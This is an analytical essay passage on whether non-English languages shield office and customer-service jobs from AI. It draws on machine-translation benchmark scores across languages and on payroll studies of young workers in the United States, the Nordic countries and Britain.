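Klarna used ordinary offshoring before AI. According to Outsource Accelerator's *Klarna's Quiet Second Leg*, it transferred 250 customer-service jobs from Sweden and Germany to Foundever, an outsourcing firm, in August 2023. It moved about 750 in all, to ten countries, half a year before it announced what its AI assistant could do. Outsource Accelerator promotes outsourcing for a living and wants to show that AI doesn't replace it, but the order of events still matters, because the Swedish language didn't keep those jobs in Sweden even when translation software played no known part.

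That route is limited because only so many Swedish speakers will work in cheaper countries. Once a company runs out of them, it can give translation software to people who don't speak Swedish or have AI answer the calls. Both options need software that handles Swedish well. With such software, a six-minute call in the invented example costs 0.20 euros with AI and 2.40 euros with a foreign worker using translation software.

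Automation leaves foreign workers with the calls that need a person, for example to calm an angry customer or make an exception to the rules. Mistranslation also does the most harm in these calls, so a company may prefer to keep a few Swedes to answer them. Automation will therefore probably affect most customer-service workers in small-language countries before offshoring through translation does. The cases so far fit this prediction, but a large operator that served Danes or Finns through translation, with published staff numbers, would be a good reason to reconsider it.

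Politics could push in the same direction. According to HRD, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require employers to notify the Department of Labor before moving call-center work abroad and would cut off federal grants to some of them. If European governments adopted similar rules, a Danish insurer would find it harder to use human agents in Manila, and an AI agent would look cheaper by comparison.

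## How well AI works in languages other than English

AI can take over the Danish letter-writer's job only if it handles Danish well. AI companies train their systems on far more English than Danish text, so AI's mistakes in other languages might protect workers outside the English-speaking countries. Annual translation tests are a good way to check this, because they cover many languages and people judge the results. In 2025 the best AI systems already matched or beat professional translators in most large languages. They were still behind in Estonian and Icelandic, but much of that gap closed in 2026.

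### How researchers score translations

The main test of machine translation is the yearly competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), in which dozens of systems translate the same texts. For most languages, bilingual raters compare each translation with the original. They mark each mistake, label it minor or major, and score the passage, usually about 100 words, from 0 to 100. Marking the mistakes first makes the score less arbitrary. For a few language pairs, the raters also classify each mistake, for example as a mistranslation or a grammar error, and a formula subtracts points based on its type and severity.

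Raters still disagree a lot in some languages. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) measured how closely raters' scores for the same passages matched. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the figure was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, 0.69 for Icelandic and 0.23 for Chinese. A score of 85 therefore doesn't mean the same thing in every language. It is safer to compare a system's score with the score the same group of raters gave a professional translation of the same text.

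Software can score translations much more cheaply than people can. Some programs compare a translation with a human one, some check it only against the original text, and the newest ask an AI model to mark errors as a human rater would. All of them can mislead. In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first by automatic scores in all but one language pair, but people ranked it well below the best systems. Its developers had trained it using similar scoring programs. Briva-Iglesias and Dogru (2025), in *AI agents may be worth the hype but not the resources (yet)*, had a legal contract and a news text translated from English into Spanish, Catalan and Turkish. Google Translate did best on the automatic scores, but professional translators preferred an early OpenAI reasoning model in five of six comparisons. WMT (2026) planned to have people judge all the 2026 entries instead of using automatic scores to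 eliminate the weaker ones.

AI raters are better than the older programs but can also disagree with people. Human judges of the 2026 competition ranked translations that humans had written from scratch first, while the AI rater in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked them in the middle. The human judges aren't necessarily right, and *REBEAL* (2026) argues that human translations are no longer the best available.

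### Large and small languages in 2025

The table shows the scores human raters gave in 2025 to translations from English. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best AI system in every row except Chinese, where a competition entry called Algharb won. Claude 4, from Anthropic, was another leading model at the time.

| Into | Professional translator | Best AI system | Difference | Claude 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
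| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | +12.9 | 75.9 |
| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | +6.3 | 86.9 |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | +4.2 | 79.6 |
| Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | +3.0 | 85.6 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | −3.4 | 79.3 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | −4.3 | 53.0 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | −9.9 | 47.8 |

The professional translations that AI outperformed were not edited as carefully as a publisher or a court would require, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. But most business letters aren't edited that carefully either.

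The last column shows that the choice of model also matters more in small languages. Claude 4 was at most about 9 points behind the winner in the larger languages, but 26 points behind in Estonian and 30 in Icelandic. A company in Prague could have used almost any leading model, while one in Reykjavik had to pick the right one and would still have got worse results than a person would have produced.

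### What changed in 2026

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) compares the team's own entry in the 2026 competition with six of the strongest systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. For each language, it reports the team's score and how far that score was from the six systems' average, which together give the average. The table compares this with the average of the six best AI systems in each language in 2025. Both columns are new calculations and cover only languages for which raters judged most of the texts in 2026, which leaves out German.

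| From English into | Six best AI systems, 2025 | Six strong AI systems, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese | 84.4 | 88.5 |
| Russian | 77.9 | 81.6 |
| Ukrainian | 89.1 | 84.6 |
| Estonian | 70.8 | 80.3 |
| Icelandic | 64.4 | 82.5 |
| Armenian | – | 82.2 |
| Kazakh | – | 81.5 |

In 2025 Icelandic was 19 points below the average of Japanese, Russian and Ukrainian, and Estonian was 13 points below. In 2026 the gaps were about 2 and 5 points. The texts and raters changed between the two years, which may be why Ukrainian seems to have got worse, so the exact figures aren't reliable. But a change in raters is unlikely to explain why the Icelandic gap shrank by 17 points. If anything, the comparison understates the progress, because the 2025 column uses the best six systems for each language and the 2026 column uses the same six for all of them.

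Some of the 2026 systems combine several models and check their own output, which costs more than using one model once. A company that wants to run AI on its own computers, perhaps to keep customers' data in-house, usually has to use a smaller model, and smaller models do worse in small languages. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, tested such models and two commercial translation services on the 2026 texts and had an AI model rate the translations. Most of them work for Cohere, which makes the first system in the table.

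| System | German | Danish | Finnish | Estonian | Icelandic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Small Translate, correcting its own drafts | 89.7 | 89.1 | 86.1 | 73.5 | 67.2 |
| DeepL | 86.4 | 88.6 | 85.0 | 81.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 (large version) | 87.0 | 85.5 | 83.4 | 75.6 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | 89.6 | 88.5 | 82.6 | 53.1 | 41.3 |

AI does about as well in Danish as in German, although about 15 times as many people speak German. So the Danish letter-writer gets essentially no protection from AI being bad at Danish. Irish is in a similar position to Icelandic. Cohere's system scores 69.6 in Irish, while GPT-OSS, a free model from OpenAI that scores 79.1 in German, scores only 50.7. Cohere trained its base model on Danish text from the start but added Irish, Maltese, Estonian and Icelandic only in later training. The AI rater may also be less reliable in these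 languages. Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere blame such a rater for the fact that one training step made their model worse in some low-resource languages.

### Low-resource languages and dialects

Translation scores vary much more in low-resource languages than in the small European ones. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.9 in Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, while the human translator scored 92.6. Shy-hunyuan-MT, which did well in most languages, scored 1.7.

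In Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, no system reached 10 points, and many wrote Swahili instead. But the human translator scored 9.6 and the raters barely agreed (0.17), so the scores may reflect the raters or the translator more than the AI. In 2026, scores for Kazakh and Armenian were close to those for larger languages, while Belarusian was behind at 76.5.

Automatic scores suggest a moderate gap for some other languages. In *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored 80.0 in Azerbaijani and 87.1 in Bulgarian. The paper's own 12-billion-parameter model scored higher than Gemini in Azerbaijani, at 87.8, but such a small model may simply have learned to write text that the scoring program rates highly, so these scores call for caution.

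*WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that the 2026 machine translation competition would include Northern Sámi, spoken in northern Scandinavia and Finland, and Ladin and Ligurian, two small languages of northern Italy. One entry for Northern Sámi used the old method of dictionaries and translation rules, according to the program in *WMT26* (Machine Translate, 2026).

Languages like Maasai and Ligurian protect few jobs, even where AI can't handle them. Many Maasai also speak Swahili, and nearly all Ligurian speakers speak Italian. Offices in Kenya and Italy mostly work in bigger languages, which AI handles better.

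Dialects are more likely to protect workers because customers use them on the phone. In 2025, systems that should have written Egyptian Arabic often wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety that Arabs learn at school. As a result, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.6, against 78.5 for the human translator, but GPT-4.1 scored 77.0. In Cohere's 2026 test, which used an AI rater, DeepL scored 57.6 in Egyptian Arabic and Gemma 4, a small free model, scored 87.5. The dialect therefore protects every Egyptian who deals with customers, not just those who check AI's output, but only until their employer picks a better product.

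### Speech

Speech is harder for AI than text. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system for Russian, where the top scores were 94.8 for fiction and 77.0 for speech. The speech passages came from YouTube clips of 30 to 50 seconds, and most systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes.

For 2026, Kanojia and colleagues' figures imply that the six strong systems averaged about 83 on everything except speech and about 77 on speech. Human translators working from scratch scored 83.8 and 83.4 respectively. The comparison is rough because the human figures cover six language pairs and the AI figures cover 16, but it suggests that human scores drop little when the source is a recording, while AI scores still drop by about 6 points.

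This test is also easier than a phone call, because the systems could take their time and the speaker never interrupted. AI phone agents struggle with noise, accents and interruptions even in English. Workers who talk to customers are therefore better protected than those who write to them, in every language, though probably not for long. Companies will probably automate written customer service first, as Klarna did.

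### From translation to other office work

Customer service takes more than translation, since an AI system that answers an Estonian customer also has to understand the request and apply the company's rules. But translation quality sets a rough lower limit on how well AI can do such work, because an employer could have the AI translate the customer's email into English, work out the answer in English and translate the reply back into Estonian. If each translation had a 5% chance of a serious mistake, about 10% of exchanges would include one, in addition to any mistakes the AI would make with an English customer. If the AI does better working directly in Estonian, the employer can have it do that instead.

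The argument doesn't cover knowledge that exists mainly in the local language. A model may translate Estonian well but answer questions about Estonian insurance law poorly, because little has been written about it in English. An employer can give the model the relevant laws and the company's past letters, which should help a good deal but won't cover what nobody has written down.

Small models probably fall short of this limit more often. The 2026 conference also tested tasks such as answering questions and summarizing in several languages, and the title of the organizers' report describes small models as "not yet polyglots".

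The contract study is weak evidence that the gap between languages shrinks as models improve, because its two texts had only 653 words in total and the models date from 2024. Professional translators rated accuracy on a scale from 1 to 4. Google Translate scored 3.81 in Spanish and 3.56 in Catalan, while the OpenAI model scored 3.92 and 3.94. The later results for Icelandic and Estonian fit this pattern.

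### Errors in fluent text

Systems with high average scores still translate some passages badly. At Cohere, Kocmi and colleagues had people check one strong system's translations of the competition's texts from 2024 and 2026. In nine widely spoken languages, 16% of translated passages from the 2024 texts and 24% from the 2026 texts contained at least one major error. The system was the same, so the increase reflects harder texts. In 2026 the share was 37% for German and 14% for French. Ordinary text is easier, and an early version of Cohere's model translated more than 90% of its training documents without a major error, as judged by software.

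The people who rely on a translation often can't find these errors. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, by Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues (2025), reviews research on how people use such software. Clumsy wording reduces readers' trust more than wrong meaning does, although wrong meaning does more harm. Some users check a translation by having the software translate it back into their own language, which in one experiment made people more confident but did not improve the translations. People whose job is to find mistakes also miss them. A researcher who rechecked the Serbian results from 2025 found that raters had left some words that don't exist in Serbian unmarked and had marked correct passages as errors.

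So a clerk in Manila who knows no Danish can't reliably check Danish letters, and the insurer needs someone who can. This protects only the people who do the checking. They have to read every letter, because the bad ones look like the good ones. If reading a letter takes a third as long as writing one, the insurer needs a third as many Danish speakers as before.

Software could take over some of the checking. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that on some tasks AI raters agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, though agreement was low in both cases. Other automatic checks are worse. Kanojia and colleagues generated up to 26 translations of each document and used scoring programs to choose the best one. For Belarusian, 63 of the 198 chosen texts were in Ukrainian or Russian, and for Kazakh 54 were in another language,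 nearly always Russian. The programs gave high scores to fluent text regardless of its language. A simple language check fixed that problem, but the programs also often chose translations from weaker models, which human raters scored 14 to 17 points below those of the strongest systems.

### Liability and local knowledge

Whether an employer pays for a human check depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose checking a letter takes five minutes and costs 2.50 euros, and 2% of letters contain a serious mistake that the checker would catch. Checking is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than 125 euros on average (2.50 divided by 0.02). A wrong delivery date costs less than that, and a wrong dose of medicine costs far more. If better AI reduced the share to 0.2%, the threshold would rise to 1,250 euros, and many of the remaining checkers would lose their work.

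The law can require employers to check translations even when it isn't worthwhile for them, as the American rules on translations for patients do. Carpuat and colleagues note that in medical and legal settings, where errors can do the most damage, it may be unclear who is responsible for a wrong translation. To avoid this question, a hospital or law firm can have a qualified person approve the text. This protects the jobs of the doctors or lawyers who sign, but not those of the assistants who used to write the drafts.

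People often use machine translation more loosely than the rules allow, sometimes without checking it even when an error could be serious. Carpuat and colleagues cite a survey of 2,520 British public service workers in which a third had used machine translation at work, most of them in health and social care. Few had any training in it, and many used Google Translate or ChatGPT on their own phones.

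Local knowledge protects anyone whose job depends on it, including people who never look at AI's output. A good translator knows who will read a text and what it is for, and can spot mistakes in the original. A claims handler in Aarhus may know which local builders exaggerate their bills. But this protection doesn't come from language, since a claims handler in Leeds has the same advantage in English.

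## AI and employment in countries that do not speak English

AI now writes Danish about as well as German, so the Danish language should no longer protect office jobs in Denmark from any losses AI is causing elsewhere. American payroll data show a relative decline in young people's employment in the jobs that AI can help with most, while studies of Finland and Norway find little or no such decline. Language could explain the difference, but so could labor law, schooling and how each country's statisticians record jobs.

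### Direct tests of language

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether AI displaces fewer workers where people work in a language other than English. A direct test would have to compare similar regions, firms or occupations that differ mainly in the language of work. The Upwork study that Wong described doesn't do this, because everyone in it worked in English.

The closest evidence covers AI use rather than employment. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025) finds that people in countries with low-resource languages use AI less than half as much as people elsewhere. Much of that gap comes from other differences between the countries. After controlling for these, the share of people who use AI is still about 20% lower, which the paper attributes to language. Many of the users may not be writing in their own language, and *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*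 (2026) notes that there has been little research on which languages people use with the major AI products.

Studies of employment can't isolate the effect of language either, because of how they measure exposure to AI. The most common score estimates the share of an occupation's tasks for which a language model could cut the time needed by at least half, with tasks that need additional software counting half as much. The scores are based on descriptions of American jobs, and researchers in Finland and Norway apply them unchanged. A claims clerk in Helsinki therefore gets the same score as one in Chicago. If AI were bad at Finnish, the Finnish clerk would be less exposed than the score suggests, and the measured effect in Finland would be smaller, but strict labor laws or slow adoption could produce the same result.

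### Young Americans in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. The study followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

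Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). In July 2025 the shortfall was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%. Firms mainly hired fewer young people rather than losing or dismissing more of them. The decline was largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it as an aid.

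Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, and checked how much of the gap other differences between the occupations could explain.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment, ages 22–25 |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 18% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18% |
| Working from home | 15% |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9% (could be zero) |
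| All three | 8% (could be zero) |

Controlling for education halves the gap. Young graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as employers hiring too many of them in 2021. Or AI may be best at the things people learn in college, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured the effect of AI.

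Some researchers think the trouble started earlier, including Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. The OECD (2026) sees no evidence so far that AI is causing young people's weak job prospects, and says the trend began before language models. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that exposed and unexposed occupations had diverged before, especially during the pandemic. But by November 2022 the exposed occupations had returned to about their earlier position, so the later fall is more than a return to normal.

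The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so 19% is probably too high for the United States as a whole.

### What the Nordic records show

Nordic governments keep monthly records of nearly every employee's pay and occupation, which makes it possible to repeat the American analysis on whole countries.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compares Danish workers who used chatbots with those who did not. In late 2024, the researchers surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, ranging from accountants to teachers. They linked the answers to official records up to December 2024. Using difference-in-differences, they found no effect on pay or hours, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Chatbot users were somewhat more likely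 to move to a new occupation. Those who did saw their pay grow 12 percentage points faster than that of other employed people, but there were too few of them to change the average.

This result and the American one answer different questions, though they are often presented as opposites. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations by their exposure to AI, without knowing which firms use it. When Humlum and Vestergaard made a similar comparison in Denmark, they also found that young people's employment had fallen in exposed jobs. The fall was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others, which suggests that something else caused it. But about 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to support their use, so the two groups of workplaces differ less than the comparison implies. Firms may also hire fewer juniors because they expect AI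 to improve, whether or not they use it yet. Denmark therefore looks like the United States on the measure that both studies use, though the Danish study's main results don't include the size of the fall.

The results for Finland are different. *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* (Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) closely followed the American method, using records of all private-sector employees up to September 2025. Employment of 26- to 30-year-olds declined slightly, but by similar amounts in exposed and unexposed occupations. Comparisons within the same firm showed that young people's employment had, if anything, grown in the more exposed occupations. The study found no lasting difference in pay.

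Two studies of Norway agree with the Finnish one. Facius and Iacono (2026), in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, used records from 2015 to March 2025 and found a small fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in jobs exposed to AI, though the true effect could be zero. When they repeated one test with a false, earlier release date for ChatGPT, the estimated effect for most age groups was larger than with the real date, so at least part of the fall seems to come from an older trend.

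*Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) uses Norwegian private-sector data up to February 2026. Among 21- to 30-year-olds, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew about 2% more than in the least exposed fifth, with a margin of error from 2% less to 7% more. This age group is wider than the American one, and the American gap is much smaller after 25. If the American data had equal numbers of people aged 22–25 and 26–30, the gap for both together would be about 11%, still outside the Norwegian margin. But that margin is valid only if the two groups of occupations would have grown equally without AI, and in Norway the difference between them had already varied by more than 10% before ChatGPT existed. The Norwegian data therefore cannot rule out a moderate effect. When Hernæs and Kostøl ranked occupations by how much people use AI to do the work for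 them, a gap did begin to open among the youngest workers in the second half of 2025.

Sweden comes closest to the American result. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) compares occupations within the same employer, using records of all employees at workplaces with at least five people. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 5.5% relative to other occupations. The fall was 4.9% at ages 26–30, while employment of people over 50 rose by 1.3%. An earlier version of the American study, which also compared jobs within firms, found a 13% gap in July 2025.

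A weakness in the Swedish data may have caused much of the fall. The register of occupations that the study uses ends in 2023, so someone who left a shop for an office job in 2024 could still count as a shop worker in 2025. These outdated codes seem more likely to make the effect look larger, though Lodefalk and colleagues argue that they would make it look smaller. Suppose that a quarter of the young people in exposed jobs turn 26 each year, that the same number of newcomers replace them, and that half of the newcomers are still recorded under their old jobs. Measured employment of young people in exposed jobs would then fall by an eighth in a year, even though actual employment had not changed.

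The timing fits this explanation, since the Swedish gap was close to zero through 2023 and opened in the first half of 2024, just after the register ended. The raw figures are also hard to believe. The number of young people in the most exposed jobs fell by 44% between October 2022 and early 2025, against 11% in other jobs, a far wider gap than in the United States. The main estimate is much smaller, partly because the researchers added 1 to each employer's headcount before taking logarithms, which shrinks changes at employers with few young workers. The register's end and the added 1 bias the results in opposite directions, so the true Swedish effect is unclear.

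| Country | Data up to | Ages | Employment in exposed jobs, relative to other jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | June 2026 | 22–25 | 19% lower |
| Denmark | December 2024 | Early career | Lower, but no more so at workplaces that encouraged AI |
| Sweden | June 2025 | 22–25 | 5.5% lower within the same employer |
| Finland | September 2025 | 22–25 and 26–30 | No lower |
| Norway (Facius and Iacono) | March 2025 | 22–25 | Slightly lower, could be zero |
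| Norway (Hernæs and Kostøl) | February 2026 | 21–30 | 2% higher, could be zero |

Employment among young people has fallen in two of the four Nordic countries but not in the other two. This suggests that language is not the main reason for the differences between countries, because hardly any foreigners can work in the Nordic languages and AI handles all four fairly well.

### Britain, Ireland and other parts of Europe

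Britain and Ireland speak English but are closer to the Nordic countries than to the United States in location and, to some extent, in labor law. If language protects Nordic workers, young people in Britain and Ireland should have lost more employment than young people in the Nordic countries.

The available evidence makes Britain look more like Sweden than like the United States, though its measures aren't the same as those in the table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study by the economist Bouke Klein Teeselink, which used online job advertisements and professional profiles and found that British firms with high exposure to AI had slowed their hiring, especially for junior positions. Lodefalk and colleagues list the study's fall in junior roles as 5.8%. The effect on total employment was much smaller. Hernæs and Kostøl summarize it as 0.3% lower employment for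 each standard deviation of extra exposure.

*AI job cuts hit UK hardest*, an article in the HR trade magazine HCAMag, reports on a Morgan Stanley survey of companies that had used AI for at least a year. British firms reported a net 8% fall in employment over the past year, the steepest decline in any of the countries surveyed. This is weak evidence of AI's effect, because the survey didn't compare these companies with firms that don't use AI. Britain also raised payroll taxes on employers in April 2025, and managers may prefer to attribute job cuts to technology when they had other causes.

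The evidence from Ireland is weaker. Foxxe Labs' *Ireland Emerges as Early Warning System for AI's Labour Market Impact*, a secondhand summary, reports that employment grew by 4% in sectors at high risk from AI, such as finance, and by 6.25% in low-risk sectors, such as construction and health care. Ireland has a housing shortage and an aging population, so builders and nurses would be in demand even without AI.

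Storm and colleagues found no meaningful job losses on average in Germany, according to Kauhanen and Rouvinen. Workers with deep knowledge of their field gained, while those without it, often juniors, faced a higher risk of losing their jobs. After ChatGPT came out, young people in Switzerland searched much less for apprenticeships in occupations that require strong thinking and language skills. The number of apprenticeship contracts did not fall at once, but the quality of applicants for the most exposed jobs fell. If young people elsewhere also avoid jobs they expect AI to take, employment in those jobs can fall before employers replace any workers.

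*Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) covers employment in nine broad occupational groups across European countries. The groups more exposed to AI grew faster both before and after generative AI arrived, although growth picked up most in the least exposed groups. Exposed groups did relatively worse in countries and years with more AI-related hiring, but this result depends heavily on a few countries and could be due to chance (p = 0.16 in the most cautious test). The nine groups are also too broad to show what happens to young clerks.

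### Other reasons why countries might differ

Strict dismissal rules probably don't explain why Finland and Norway show so little effect from AI, although labor law is the usual explanation. Employment protection is weakest in the United States and close to the rich-country average in Finland, and Kauhanen and Rouvinen suggest that this may let American firms reorganize faster. But the American gap came from firms hiring fewer people, which dismissal rules don't prevent. Strict rules could even widen the gap, since a firm that can't easily dismiss people later has reason to wait before hiring them. In a study by Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey of job postings in 39 countries, postings fell by an average of 6.1% in occupations with many tasks that AI could automate, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). Hernæs and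 Kostøl report that the fall was larger where employment protection was stricter. The OECD also points out that young Europeans often work on fixed-term contracts, which employers can let run out.

Collective bargaining isn't a convincing explanation either. Norwegian unions and employers negotiate pay by sector, which keeps pay differences small. Any effect of AI should therefore be on jobs rather than wages, and juniors are relatively expensive, which gives employers more reason to replace them. Other things equal, Norway should have lost more junior jobs than the United States. In Denmark, most workers in the occupations that Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed negotiate their pay every year, but their pay didn't change.

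Slow adoption might explain AI's weak effects on employment in parts of Europe, but not in the Nordic countries. In 2025, 35% of Norwegian workers used generative AI at work, against an EU average of 15%, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers*, a university press release. Finland's statistics office found that 37% of employed Finns had used it at work in the previous three months, up from 20% a year before. The two surveys evidently used different questions, because the press release puts Norway well ahead of the other Nordic countries. In an American survey, use at work was 46% in mid-2025 and 36% that December. Danes use AI about as much as Americans do. But much of this use may be light. Even at Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, bought them for their staff and offered training, only 28% of workers used one every day.

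Countries also differ in their mix of industries. The United States has an unusually large software industry, which hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. But the American gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so the drop in software hiring can't fully explain it.

Schooling could matter more than industry. More than 90% of Americans who start a bachelor's degree do so right after secondary school, compared with 20% of Finns. Many Finns aged 22 to 25 are still studying and working summer jobs, so they have not yet reached the entry-level office jobs where young Americans are losing ground. Kauhanen and Rouvinen therefore also examined ages 26 to 30 and found no such losses there either. This weakens the schooling explanation but does not rule it out, because employers may treat a 28-year-old graduate with years of part-time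 experience differently from a 23-year-old American.

Interest rates rose almost everywhere at about the time ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates reduce hiring. Sweden is a good test because its central bank raised rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. Lodefalk and colleagues examined 4.6 million job advertisements and found that postings in the occupations most exposed to AI fell behind others by about 12% after the rate increase. The further fall after ChatGPT was about 6% and could be zero. Interest rates therefore seem to account for much of the drop in Swedish job advertisements, but they do less to explain the differences between countries. Norway raised its rate from zero in September 2021 to 4.5% by January 2024, and no clear gap opened between more and less exposed occupations. In the American data, the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

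The Nordic results are harder to interpret because many Nordic companies use English for software, contracts and internal documents. Norwegian wouldn't protect those jobs from AI even if AI wrote it poorly, so finding little or no effect in Norway doesn't show that a language barrier protects jobs. Such a finding is also an unreliable guide to Japan or Korea, where few people use English at work.

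Comparing occupations within a country avoids some of this. If language still protected Norwegian workers, AI should hurt programmers, whose work is much the same in any country, more than people who talk to customers in Norwegian. The Norwegian data fit this prediction. Employment of software developers aged 21 to 30 fell quickly after 2022, while employment of young customer service agents ended near its starting level, though both occupations are among the most exposed to AI. But software also went through a worldwide slump, so the comparison is only suggestive. Swedish data suggest the opposite. Employment of payroll administrators aged 22 to 25, who presumably work mostly in Swedish, fell to about 60% of its 2022 level by early 2025, although the outdated occupation codes could have exaggerated that fall too.

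Part of the difference between the United States and the Nordic countries may come from the American sample. If national surveys are more accurate than ADP's records, the real American gap is smaller than 19% and closer to the British and Swedish gaps. The dates also matter, because the Danish data end in December 2024 and one Norwegian study ends in March 2025, while the American shortfall has grown by about a quarter since July 2025.

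### If language only delays AI

Language could also protect jobs while harming the firms that provide them. If companies in countries whose languages have few speakers start using AI later, their staff keep their jobs for a while, but foreign competitors become cheaper or better in the meantime.

Evidence on whether language delays adoption is mixed. The 20% gap in countries with low-resource languages suggests that it does. But *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) finds that in biomedical research, AI use grew faster in non-English-speaking countries. Between 2021 and 2024, the estimated share of sentences written with AI rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in papers from those countries, and from 5.7% to 17.1% in papers from English-speaking ones. The detection software flagged some sentences written before ChatGPT existed,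 so the levels are too high, but the increases are probably real. They were largest in countries where people know little English and speak a language unlike it. Scientists there have to publish in English, so AI saves them more work than it saves native speakers. Language may therefore speed up adoption in work that leaves the country in English, and slow it in work that stays in the local language.

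The effect of a delay on jobs depends on who the firm competes with. Suppose a Danish company that exports software adopts AI two years late, and its prices are 5% higher than those of foreign rivals as a result. In the formula from the trade statistics, with s = 5, its sales abroad would fall by about 18%. If AI would have replaced 10% of its staff, the delay destroys more jobs than it saves. The Danish insurer's competitors also write to their customers in Danish and face the same delay, so it loses business only if a foreign insurer enters the market with better software.

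Adopting AI late seems to have done Danish employers little harm so far. Through 2024, workplaces that encouraged chatbots grew no faster than those that didn't, so they weren't taking staff or customers from the others on any noticeable scale. But those chatbots saved most people little time. Even at the workplaces that did most to support AI, only 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. If later systems save much more time, firms that wait will fall behind faster than they did in 2024.

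A delay caused by poor AI output is likely to be short, because AI has improved quickly in Icelandic. A delay of a year or two would matter much more to an office worker close to retirement than to one who has just started.
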